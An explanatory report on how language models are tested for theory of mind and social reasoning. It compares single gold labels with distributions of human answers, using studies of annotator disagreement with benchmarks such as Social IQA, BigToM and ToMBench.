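# Single correct answers versus distributions of human answers in evaluating social reasoning

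## How are language models tested on social reasoning?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and their best-known test is the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has separated Sally's belief from the facts. Social reasoning is the everyday use of this ability, such as working out why a colleague went quiet or how a friend will take a joke.

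Researchers now put the same kind of question to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. They do this partly for practical reasons. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that people use these models as tutors, coaches and personal assistants. A tutor, for example, needs to recognise what a pupil has misunderstood. Most of the tests resemble reading-comprehension exams. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lets anyone compare a new model's results with those of older models. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed these benchmarks in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* and found that those based on short stories are still the most common.

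### What a test item looks like

A test item has a story, a question about someone in it, and usually a set of answers to choose from. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BigToM benchmark, which includes the following false-belief item, slightly shortened here. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While Noor is busy with another task, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor does not see the swap. What does Noor believe is in the pitcher, oat milk or almond milk?

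The correct answer is oat milk. BigToM pairs this item with one in which Noor sees the swap, so the correct answer is almond milk. A model that always picked the pitcher's original contents would pass the false-belief version without tracking anyone's beliefs, but it would fail the other version. Researchers call both questions first-order because they involve one person's state of mind. "What does the coworker think Noor believes?" would be second-order. Some benchmarks go up to fourth-order questions, which are hard for most people too.

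Questions about feelings have the same format. In one example from *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), a collection of about 38,000 questions, Robin plays a hero in a school play, in a struggle to the death with an angry villain. There are three options for how others would feel afterwards: "sorry for the villain", "like Robin should lose" and "hopeful that Robin will succeed", which is marked correct. Sap and colleagues explain that people typically root for the hero. That is no doubt true, but the story doesn't describe the audience, and a spectator could still sympathise with the villain. The answer therefore depends on a generalisation about audiences, unlike Noor's belief, which follows from what Noor saw.

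A researcher gives the model the story, the question and the lettered options, and asks for a letter. Models can favour an option because of its place in the list, so careful testers vary the order. For *CogToM*, a benchmark with 46 kinds of task, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked every model each question five times, with the options in different orders, and averaged the results. For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used five orders for most of their models, but kept only the option that a model chose most often, so the score doesn't show whether the model wavered between options.

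Computers can mark multiple-choice tests, but the format has well-known weaknesses. Models' training data may include very similar stories, and a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. Rocca and colleagues therefore had pairs of models play a game in which both must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating, which only works if each keeps track of what information the other has. Games like this are still uncommon. On CogToM, a more conventional test, the best models had scored above 80% by late 2025, and many questions on older types of task had become easy for nearly every model.

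### Where the correct answer comes from

A gold label, or hard label, is the single answer that a benchmark counts as correct for an item. The answer key is the full set of gold labels. Benchmark builders obtain these labels in different ways.

The story alone can determine the correct answer to a false-belief question. To build the BigToM benchmark, Gandhi and colleagues wrote a template with slots for what a character wants, sees, does and believes, plus an event that changes the situation, and had the language model GPT-4 fill in the slots. Whether the character sees the event determines what the character believes, so the gold label is set before anyone reads the finished story. However, the story must contain everything the label depends on. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) pooled questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks and excluded 50 BigToM items because their stories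 lacked an event that the gold label required.

A story's plot seldom settles what a character feels or intends, so the label often comes from the person who wrote the item. Chen and colleagues wrote the stories for ToMBench themselves and gave each question one correct option. When they disagreed about an answer, they discussed it and nearly always reached agreement. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The first question asks whether Mike likely shows pride, guilt, shame or disappointment. A second question asks why Mike feels guilty rather than proud. Guilt is therefore compatible with the same story, given some further fact about Mike, and the answer to the first question depends a good deal on the word "likely".

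Crowd workers can also decide which answer is correct. For Social IQA, Sap and colleagues paid online workers to write questions and answers, then asked other workers to pick the right option. They used the majority's choice as the correct answer, or gold label, and dropped questions that had no majority. People who supply answers or ratings in this way are called annotators. With three annotators, two votes are enough to make an answer correct, and the outvoted annotator's answer is counted as a mistake.

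"Correct" can therefore mean that the answer follows from the story, that the writer intended it, or that most people picked it. These claims differ, and published answer keys rarely indicate which one applies. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that all reference answers in machine learning, including those from measuring instruments, result from human choices that could have been different. Even so, the choices behind the example of Noor's oat milk may leave less room for argument than those behind the example of Robin's audience.

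Once the key exists, scoring is simple. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label:

accuracy = number of matching answers ÷ number of items

An answer scores 1 if it matches the official one and 0 otherwise, even if it is reasonable. Chung and colleagues scored 11,117 questions this way, and also gave 0 to replies that were not a valid choice. They then computed accuracy separately for each of the nine benchmarks and took the plain average, so that the large benchmarks would not dominate. Their selection has 2,533 questions from OpenToM and 154 from Hi-ToM. A model with 90% on OpenToM and 40% on Hi-ToM would average 65% across the two if each benchmark counted equally, and 87% if each question did. Scores also depend on the number of options. Blind guessing is right 50% of the time on a question with two options and about 7% of the time on a Hi-ToM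 question, which has fifteen.

### One set of votes, three kinds of label

In an invented example, a friend texts, "Fine, do what you want," and ten annotators say how the friend feels. Six choose annoyed, three choose hurt and one chooses indifferent.

A benchmark builder can store these votes in three forms. The gold label, if the majority decides, is "annoyed". A soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, usually the share of annotators who chose it. Individual labels are the separate answers of identified annotators, kept without any aggregation. (In *Bridging the Gap* (2025) the corresponding terms are "aggregated" for the gold label and "disaggregated" for the other two, and both pairs of terms are in use.)

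| Form | What it records for the text message | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | annoyed | The other answers and the size of the majority |
| Soft label | annoyed 0.6, hurt 0.3, indifferent 0.1 | Who gave which answer, and how many people answered |
| Individual labels | A1 annoyed, A2 hurt, A3 annoyed, A4 annoyed, A5 indifferent, A6 hurt, A7 annoyed, A8 annoyed, A9 hurt, A10 annoyed | Whatever each annotator thought but did not choose |

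The gold label would be the same if all ten annotators had said "annoyed". A model scores 1 for "annoyed" and 0 for "hurt", the same score it would get for "delighted", which no annotator said. The ten annotators would average 60% accuracy on this item if their answers were scored against the label their own votes produced.

Discarding the votes can permanently lose information. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a widely used dataset of mushrooms, each labelled edible or poisonous. Its creator labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. The dataset has no record of which ones they were, so its users can't separate the poisonous mushrooms from the unknown ones.

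A soft label avoids that loss but leaves out other information. The figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could come from ten people or ten thousand, and they do not show whether the three annotators who saw hurt in this message also see it in every other curt message. Individual labels show both how many people answered and how each person labelled other messages. Anyone who has them can calculate the soft label and the majority answer, but cannot recover the ten votes from "annoyed" alone. Individual labels still omit some of what people thought. A3 chose "annoyed" and may have found "hurt" almost as plausible, but a single choice cannot record that.

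*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which research teams build systems to predict human disagreement. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated how sarcastic the reply was, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label is the share of annotators who chose each rating, which here is 0.5 for 1 and 0.25 each for 2 and 3. Competitors could try to predict the soft label or the rating a particular annotator gave.

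### Doubts about the single label

Leonardelli and colleagues trace doubts about single interpretations in language research back to 2005. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) describe asking annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed. For a sentence about a drug and a disease, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell from the sentence which was right. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the belief in one correct interpretation for every example was a myth, and that disagreement was "not noise but signal" because it helped identify unclear sentences. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to how models are scored. They wrote that more than one answer is often correct, and that even where only one is, annotators disagree so much that it is hard to say which. They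 were arguing against colleagues who wanted cleaner datasets, or wanted to test models only on items that people agree about. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the phenomenon its current name, which covers differences between annotators but excludes mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank allowed that a single truth makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for preserving human label variation as a value in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values.

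Most tests of social reasoning still have one correct answer per question. The builders of benchmarks such as ToMBench defend this format because it makes marking quick and consistent and avoids the subjective judgement of a human grader. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that many commonsense questions have no objectively correct answer. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) raises the same doubt about feelings, after four people relabelled lines of dialogue and often failed to reach a clear consensus. In effect, the two sides disagree about whether a model is wrong to read "Fine, do what you want" as hurt if only three people out of ten would read it that way.

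## When does a question about another mind have one right answer?

Whether a model is wrong to infer from "Fine, do what you want" that the speaker is hurt depends on the standard for a correct answer, and there are at least four possible standards.

The story may stipulate the answer, as it does for Noor and the oat milk. No further fact could overturn that answer, because Noor exists only in the story. With a real person, an answer may be right because it matches the person's actual state. If the sender of the text message was hurt while typing it, "hurt" is true of her whatever her readers think. The evidence may also support one answer better than the others. A man who pats all his pockets at his front door has probably lost his keys, though he could be looking for his phone. Finally, the right answer may be what most people would say. For some questions, no other kind of correctness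 is available. Whether a remark would come across as rude, for example, depends on how people would take it.

These standards usually agree, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. In the following invented case, they give different answers. Priya texts a friend, "Fine, do what you want", and later writes in her diary that she was just tired. A novelist borrows the message for a story, in which a character called Dee sends it, and reveals on the last page that Dee was jealous. A benchmark builder shows annotators the message on its own and asks how the sender feels, and most choose "annoyed". A researcher asks a thousand people who sent messages like this one how they felt, and the most common reply is "hurt".

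| What makes the answer right | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The story | jealous | The novelist decided it, on a page the annotators never saw |
| The person | tired | Priya wrote it down the same evening |
| The evidence | hurt | Most senders of such messages who felt any one thing felt this |
| The majority | annoyed | Most annotators chose it |

The builder could defend any of the four answers as the gold label. A model that answered "hurt" would have made the best use of the information it had, but it would score 0 under three of the four answer keys.

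### Asking the person concerned

A first-person label is given by the person whose mental state is in question. Such labels suit sarcasm because speakers normally know whether they meant what they said. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, introduced the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which includes the exchange where Steve says "hi!". They wrote 72 short situations, many of them involving silly or annoying behaviour, and 188 respondents typed what they would say in reply. The respondents rated each of their replies for sarcasm, from 1 to 6, only after finishing them all, so the rating task could not prompt them to be sarcastic. Other people then rated the replies on the same scale, with six observers for each respondent in the first round of the study and four in the second.

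If a rating of 4 or more counts as sarcastic, the writers considered 31% of their 7,040 replies sarcastic, and the observers 34%. Despite these similar totals, they could have disagreed about many individual replies, because cases where observers missed sarcasm would offset cases where they saw sarcasm the writer didn't intend.

An earlier dataset, *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), reports the errors separately. Twitter users each supplied one sarcastic and three ordinary tweets of their own and explained what made the first one sarcastic. Three other people then judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. These labels missed 30% of the tweets that were meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets labelled sarcastic were not meant that way.

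The choice of label also affects how well a model appears to do. Jang and Frassinelli trained three small language models on the writers' labels and again on the observers' labels. They measured performance with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the sarcasm a model finds with how often it is right when it reports sarcasm. Given both the situation and the reply, the models scored 0.72 to 0.73 on the observers' labels and 0.67 to 0.68 on the writers'. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a model, like an observer, has only outward cues. The observers' label also combines several people's judgments, so it may be more consistent than a single writer's.

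Outsiders find it harder to judge a writer's feelings than to judge sarcasm. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who ticked every emotion they thought each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six outsiders did the same for each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o, also labelled the posts.

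| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that the author had also ticked | Share of the author's labels that they found | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All of these scores are low. Li and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and found values between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models scored higher than the human outsiders because they found more of the emotions the authors had ticked. When a model named an emotion, it was right no more often than a person similar to the author was.

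Outsiders' mistakes follow a pattern. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 91% of the labels for desire and 56% of those for gratitude came from observers alone. Observers were probably reacting to words such as "want" and "thank you", which customers also use just to be polite. Longer texts may help. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,000 accounts of emotional events, averaging about 95 words, and had five observers label each of 500 of them. The most common emotions were much the same for observers and for the people in the events, but observers named fewer emotions per event, rated the negative ones as slightly weaker, and tended to see the events as more urgent.

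Adding observers would give a more precise estimate of what observers think, but it would not necessarily close the gap between them and the speaker. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) cites earlier studies in which observers consistently agreed with one another more than with the speaker.

First-person labels can also be wrong, because people can misremember or misdescribe what they felt. In Li and colleagues' study, people labelled their own posts up to a year after writing them. *ToMATO*, by Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, cites the doubtful accuracy of self-reports, along with cost and privacy, as a reason for using no human speakers. Instead, two copies of a language model, Llama 3 70B, played characters in a conversation, each with a goal and a personality that the other could not see. Before each line, the model had to complete a phrase in brackets, such as "I feel" or "I think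 that he feels", and a program deleted the bracketed text before the other character received the line. The completed phrase became the gold label for a question about that moment. The three wrong options are the same character's thoughts from other points in the conversation, so the test-taker has to work out which thought belongs to that moment.

ToMATO imitates first-person labels, but its inner speech is part of the script and hidden from the test-taker. Shinoda and colleagues therefore kept only questions that GPT-4o mini and a majority of human checkers judged valid, which should have removed many questions whose answers the conversation gave no sign of. People who took the finished test averaged 87%, and the best of the nine models tested, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 78%. People got only 72% right on questions about what a character believed when that character had misread the other's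 feelings. Some of the inner speech may still have been impossible to work out from the dialogue.

A first-person label can also be a matter of degree, because people are often unsure of their own minds. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, asked language models to estimate how sure a speaker was of something. One of their sources is a collection of video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other and how much they thought the other person liked them. Sicilia and Alikhani converted these ratings into probabilities. They write P for the speaker's own probability and p for the true one, and call the difference false uncertainty:

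false uncertainty = P − p

A speaker who is 80% sure of being liked, when the true probability is 50%, has a false uncertainty of +0.3. The models estimated such quantities poorly and explained at most 7% of the variation in people's uncertainty. In the printed extract of one call, a speaker said little more than "mm", "hmm" and "wow". A model estimated that the speaker was 90% certain of liking the other person more than chance would predict, but the speaker's own rating converted to 27%.

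### What the evidence supports

An observer who has only the text needs some way to get from what people do to what they think. Cognitive scientists often use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to other minds, the method is called Bayesian inverse planning, and Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, trace it to papers by Baker and co-workers from 2009 and 2017. Planning starts from what someone wants and believes and arrives at an action. Inverse planning goes the other way. The observer takes each possible state of mind, asks how likely the action would be if the person were in it, and weighs that by how likely the state was to begin with:

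P(state | action) = P(action | state) × P(state) ÷ P(action)

The result is the posterior, the probability of the state once the observer has taken the action into account.

Liao and colleagues describe a woman, Jessica, who tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet. Kevin looks and finds nothing. Jessica may have made an honest mistake, or she may have misled him on purpose. They give no probabilities for these, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that on 80 occasions of this kind Jessica means to help on 70 and to mislead on 10. When she means to help, she misremembers and sends Kevin to an empty cabinet one time in five, which makes 14 occasions. When she means to mislead, she sends him to an empty cabinet six times in ten and otherwise claims not to know, which makes 6. Kevin therefore finds an empty cabinet on 20 occasions, and on 14 of these Jessica was trying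 to help. In the terms of the formula:

P(honest mistake | empty cabinet) = (0.875 × 0.2) ÷ (0.875 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.6) = 0.175 ÷ 0.25 = 0.7

The correct response to "Was it an honest mistake?" is thus a probability, 0.7 for a mistake and 0.3 for misdirection. Most benchmarks can't accept that response because they use forced choice, a format in which the test-taker must pick exactly one answer. The best pick here would be "honest mistake", and a model that gave it a probability of 0.99 would get full marks, even though that is far too high for the evidence. Liao and colleagues' own system computes a probability for every candidate answer, but its 92.56% accuracy on one benchmark depends only on which answer it ranked first.

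New evidence or a different starting assumption can change the answer completely. If we learn that Jessica believed all along that the magazine was on the table, an honest mistake becomes very unlikely, and the same words suggest deliberate misdirection. Someone whom Jessica has often tricked might start out thinking help and mischief equally likely. The same calculation then gives 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or a 0.25 probability that she made an honest mistake. Both observers have applied the rule correctly, yet they would choose opposite answers. Evidence therefore determines one right answer only for people who start with the same assumptions, and a five-line story rarely supplies those.

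### A divided group and an uncertain person

Suppose that 100 people read about Jessica and Kevin, and 70 of them choose "honest mistake". Two very different groups of readers could produce this result, so it doesn't show that readers are about 70% sure.

| Group | What its members think | Forced-choice votes | Average stated probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 70 people are certain it was a mistake, 30 are certain it was not | 70 to 30 | 0.7 |
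| Uncertain | All 100 people are 70% sure it was a mistake | 100 to 0 | 0.7 |

Everyone in the uncertain group picks the likelier option, so the vote is unanimous despite their doubt. If they instead chose at random in proportion to their belief, the vote would split about 70 to 30, as in the divided group. The average probability is 0.7 in both groups, so it can't distinguish them either. A researcher needs each person's own probability to tell the groups apart.

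Neither group has to be right. Given Jessica's record, the posterior is 0.7 even if all 100 readers are certain that she lied. A soft label made from their votes would match the posterior only under special conditions, for example if every reader knew her record and chose each answer at random with its posterior probability.

Ratings are also hard to interpret because a single number can reflect both people's judgment and how sure they are of it. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer benchmark questions by moving a slider from 0 to 100, then report their confidence on a second slider. One question asked how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is, and the average answer was 69. Without the second slider, we couldn't tell whether people were quite sure the remark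 was fairly supportive or thought it was probably supportive but weren't sure.

Ying and colleagues use a photograph known as The Dress to show that people can disagree confidently even about something measurable. The photograph, of a black and blue dress, spread online in February 2015 because many people saw the dress as white and gold. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, asked 1,401 people to describe it in their own words. Of these, 57% said blue and black, 30% white and gold, and 11% blue and brown. But *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (2017) reports two online surveys, with 13,417 participants in total, in which 59% and 56% remembered first seeing white and gold. An answer key based on the majority would have been right about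 the dress in the first study and wrong in the second. Picture size may partly explain the difference, since Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that larger versions made more people see white and gold.

Only about 1% of the people in the online surveys said that the colours had looked ambiguous or kept switching, so their first impressions came close to those of a purely divided group. But among Lafer-Sousa and colleagues' participants who already knew the picture, 45% said it had changed for them at some point. Seeing a colour is also different from being sure of it. Someone who sees white and gold but has read in the news that the dress is blue and black would be wise to bet on blue and black.

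The usual explanation resembles the case of Jessica's two observers. To work out an object's colour, the visual system has to discount the colour of the light falling on it, and the photograph contains conflicting clues about the light. People who assume bluish daylight subtract blue and see white and gold, while those who assume a yellowish bulb subtract yellow and see blue and black. Consistent with this, participants in the online surveys who believed that the dress was in shadow, where light is bluer, were more likely to see white and gold. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress into scenes with obvious lighting, most people saw the colours expected under that lighting, so better evidence largely removed the disagreement.

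The answer format may have exaggerated the split. Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes an experiment in which Bosco Tjan's team asked students to match the dress to colour patches without naming any colours. Their matches were spread along a continuum, but when the same students had to name the colours, they mostly gave one of the two familiar answers. But Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found three clusters when they used colour matching with a much larger sample, so the camps are probably real, though less sharply separated than the colour names make them seem.

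### Does a hidden fact settle the answer?

One objection is that every question about another mind may have one right answer, and disagreement only shows that some people have missed it. The dress is black and blue, Priya was tired, and Jessica either meant to mislead Kevin or didn't.

A question about an invented character's feelings has no single right answer if the story doesn't settle it, because there is nothing more to discover. The audience at Robin's school play, for example, never existed, so nobody can ask them how they felt. The case for one right answer is stronger with real people, but their feelings are often mixed. Of Sun and colleagues' 1,000 narrators, 456 reported positive emotions about the event they described and 771 reported negative ones, so at least 227 reported both. If a test made those people choose between "hopeful" and "anxious", both answers could be true.

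Sometimes a question has one right answer that can't be worked out from the test material. *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* makes this point about a brain-imaging study that treated black and blue as the accurate way to see the photograph of the dress. It accepts that the dress is those colours, but notes that the people in the scanner had only an overexposed picture to go on. Priya's readers are in the same position. Nothing in "Fine, do what you want" shows that she was tired, so anyone who gave that answer would have been right by luck.

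Hidden facts are still useful for marking if models may answer with probabilities and there are many cases. Sicilia and Alikhani start from the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the thing was true and 0 if it wasn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Jessica turns out to have been honest in 70 of 100 cases like Kevin's. Someone who said 0.7 every time would average 0.21. Always saying 0.5 would average 0.25, and always being certain that she was honest would average 0.30. The reader who judged the evidence correctly gets the best score, even though no reader could have told the honest cases from the others. This kind of marking requires many first-person labels, which are rare. Most large collections of emotion data contain only observers' labels.

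## How often do people disagree with the benchmarks' answer keys?

Observers supply most of the labels in tests of social reasoning, so researchers can check an answer key by asking new observers the same questions and seeing whether they agree with it. Several research groups have done this, and their results depend heavily on how they asked. For Social IQA, which includes the question about Robin's school play, published disagreement rates range from about 13% to 32%.

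### How three benchmarks got their keys

The workers who wrote Social IQA's questions also wrote two correct answers to each. Wrong options are harder to produce because people writing deliberately wrong answers tend to leave clues, such as negations. Sap and colleagues therefore took some of the wrong options from correct answers to a different question about the same story. In one story, Alex spills food on the floor. The question is what Alex will want to do next, and the correct answer is "mop up". Other workers said what Alex needed to do before the spill, and an answer like "get ready to eat" makes a wrong option that still reads naturally.

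Three workers then answered each question, and five workers repeated the check for the questions reserved for testing models. After removing the questions without a majority answer, Sap and colleagues gave 900 questions from each of two reserved sets to three new workers, who scored 87% and 84%. The new workers still missed the official answer about one time in seven.

BigToM's answer key comes from its template, so the main risk is a story that doesn't fit the template. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the 200 sets of story parts and judged that 92% and 96% followed the required structure. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the tests contained errors of common sense. They also had 200 people rate how clear the correct answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. BigToM's questions scored an average of 1.5 points higher than Social IQA's and 0.3 points higher than questions written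 by researchers. Those ratings covered only the easiest type of question, in which the story says whether the character saw the change.

In BigToM's hardest type of question, the story describes what the character does after a change but doesn't say whether the character noticed it. In one story, Noor makes a latte with the milk in the pitcher, and the reader has to say what she believes is in it. The answer key says oat milk, but Noor might have seen that the milk had been swapped and been too busy to care. On these questions, people agreed with the key 72% of the time when the character was supposed to have missed the change, and 82% when the character was supposed to have noticed it. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character knew.

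Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) settled their disagreements about ToMBench's 2,860 questions by discussion and rewording, and ended up agreeing on 99.4% of the answers. Because they had discussed the questions, that figure is weak evidence of how other people would answer. Twenty graduate students who had taken no part in the discussions averaged 85.4% across the eight tasks. They did best on hints (97.1%) and worst on stories about persuading someone (70.0%), where the question writers had agreed on 95% of the answers.

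Newer benchmarks often revise or drop questions that produce disagreement. For CogToM, Tong and colleagues had 42 trained graduate students annotate in rotation, with two answering each question independently. If their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, or an annotator reported a quality problem, another expert consulted them and revised or dropped the question. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on dialogues, kept 83% of the questions in its backward-looking task but only 54% of those that ask how a dialogue will continue. Specialists then scored almost perfectly on the remaining questions. A high human score on a filtered test is partly a result of the filtering, so it doesn't show how often people would agree about dialogues in general.

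### Nine benchmarks put to new readers

The slider study by Ying and colleagues is the widest check so far. They took 30 questions at random from each of nine benchmarks and collected 2,685 responses to individual questions from their 117 participants. Seven of the benchmarks belong to BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The other two are BigToM and the ambiguous stories in ToMBench.

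Participants responded with sliders from 0 to 100, so Ying and colleagues had to convert the ratings into choices. When a question had several written options, each had its own slider, and the option a person rated highest counted as their answer. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a remark is ironic, had a single slider, and any rating on the same side of 50 as the answer key counted as agreement. Questions about social support have three possible labels, so a rating up to 33 counted as "unsupportive", 34 to 66 as "neutral" and 67 or more as "supportive".

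| Benchmark | What people judged | Agreement with the key | Expected from guessing | People per question (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | Which option is more ethical | 88% | 33% or 50% | 10 |
| BigToM | What a character believes or will do | 82% | 50% | 9.5 |
| Dark humor detection | Whether a text is a dark joke | 73% | 50% | 22 |
| Fantasy reasoning | What follows in an imaginary world | 73% | 50% | 7 |
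| Irony identification | Whether a text is ironic | 73% | 50% | 9 |
| Moral permissibility | Whether an act is permissible | 72% | 50% | 11 |
| Social IQA | Feelings, motives and likely actions | 68% | 33% | 6 |
| ToMBench ambiguous stories | What people think or mean in unclear situations | 53% | 25% | 4 |
| Social support | How supportive a remark is | 45% | 33% | 11 |

The plain average of the nine figures is 69.7%. The 45% agreement with the key for social support is poor, but a little better than guessing. The task has three labels, so someone who placed the slider at random would match the key about a third of the time. Ying and colleagues describe the result as below chance because they list chance as 50%. The key's label for the remark about "the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", although participants rated it 69 on average.

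Converting ratings into single answers loses a lot of information. On a yes-or-no question, a rating of 51 counts the same as a rating of 100, while 49 counts as the opposite answer. This matters because people often gave middling ratings and said they were confident in them. In one Social IQA question, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the reader has to say why. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Most participants rated all three as highly likely. The official answer is the second, so a person who rated the first one point higher than the second would count as disagreeing with the key.

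Very different patterns of answers could produce BigToM's average of 82%. About a fifth of the readers may have slipped or dissented on each of the 30 questions, in which case the majority would always match the key. Or everyone may have agreed with the key on 25 questions and rejected it on the other five. Only the second pattern would mean that a sixth of the sampled keys were wrong.

The patterns also differ in how far the result can be trusted. The usual margin of error for a percentage is

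margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share who agreed and n is the number of independent answers. If the 285 BigToM trials were all independent, the margin would be about 4 points either way. If everyone gave the same answer to any given question, there would really be only 30 independent results, and the margin would be about 14 points. The truth lies somewhere between. Thirty questions are therefore enough to show that people agree with the key far more on simple ethical questions than on social support. They are too few to establish that BigToM's key is better than Social IQA's, and they can't identify the faulty keys among the thousands of questions that nobody rechecked.

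### Rating the options one at a time

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that the correct answer to an everyday question should be the most plausible one. If so, the other options shouldn't matter when judging an answer, unless that answer is something like "none of the above". They took 125 questions from Social IQA and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a test of general knowledge about everyday life, and split each question into question-and-answer pairs. Five people rated each pair from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), for a total of 5,000 ratings. Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question.

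One of the Social IQA questions concerns Ash, who "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed". How will Ash feel as a result?

| Option | Ratings from five people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average plausibility rating, but it is wrong according to the answer key. In both benchmarks, the answer rated most plausible differed from the gold label on 28 of 125 questions (22.4%).

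In many of these questions, the gold label was rated only slightly below the top option. Across all 125 Social IQA questions, the gold label averaged 3.86 and the highest-rated option 3.98. That difference comes entirely from the 28 questions where the two weren't the same, so the gold label averaged about half a point lower on those. One person can change an average of five ratings by that much. For example, "relieved" would have tied with "proud" if the person who rated it 2 had rated it 5.

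Even so, when Palta and colleagues read the 56 questions they had flagged, they found something wrong with nearly all of them. The most common faults were ambiguity and options that didn't fit the question. In one, Skylar isn't sure the stove is off and goes back to check, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. The options are "anxious", "needed to have turned on the toaster" and "good". "Anxious" and "good" look like answers to a question about Skylar's feelings, so they may have been borrowed from another question as wrong options. Palta and colleagues also read an equal number of unflagged questions, most of which had no obvious fault.

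They then showed people each question with all its options and asked for the single best answer. Five people answered each question, and five more were added if no option led by at least two votes. They also gave nine language models the same test. The table shows the share of questions on which each matched the gold label. The model scores are outdated, since all nine models date from 2023 or early 2024 and far stronger ones have replaced them.

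| Who answered | Social IQA, flagged | Social IQA, other | CommonsenseQA, flagged | CommonsenseQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (vote) | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| Yi 9B | 73.1% | 91.0% | 74.1% | 85.2% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |

People and models both scored lower on the flagged questions, and the models' scores fell further on average. If these questions were simply hard, people's scores should have fallen less than they did. But each percentage for flagged questions is based on fewer than 30 questions, so a single question changes it by almost four points.

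### Why the estimates for Social IQA differ

When people saw all the options together, the majority's choice matched the key on over 87% of questions in both benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the 22.4% mismatch when people rated each option separately, since the questions were the same. Social IQA has four estimates of how well people agree with its key.

| Study | What people did | What counted as their answer | Agreement with the key |
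|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Chose the correct answer | The choices of three new workers | 84% and 87% |
| Palta and colleagues | Chose the best answer | The majority of five or ten people | Over 87% |
| Palta and colleagues | Rated one option without seeing the others | The option with the highest average | 77.6% |
| Ying and colleagues | Rated every option on a slider | Each person's highest-rated option | 68% |

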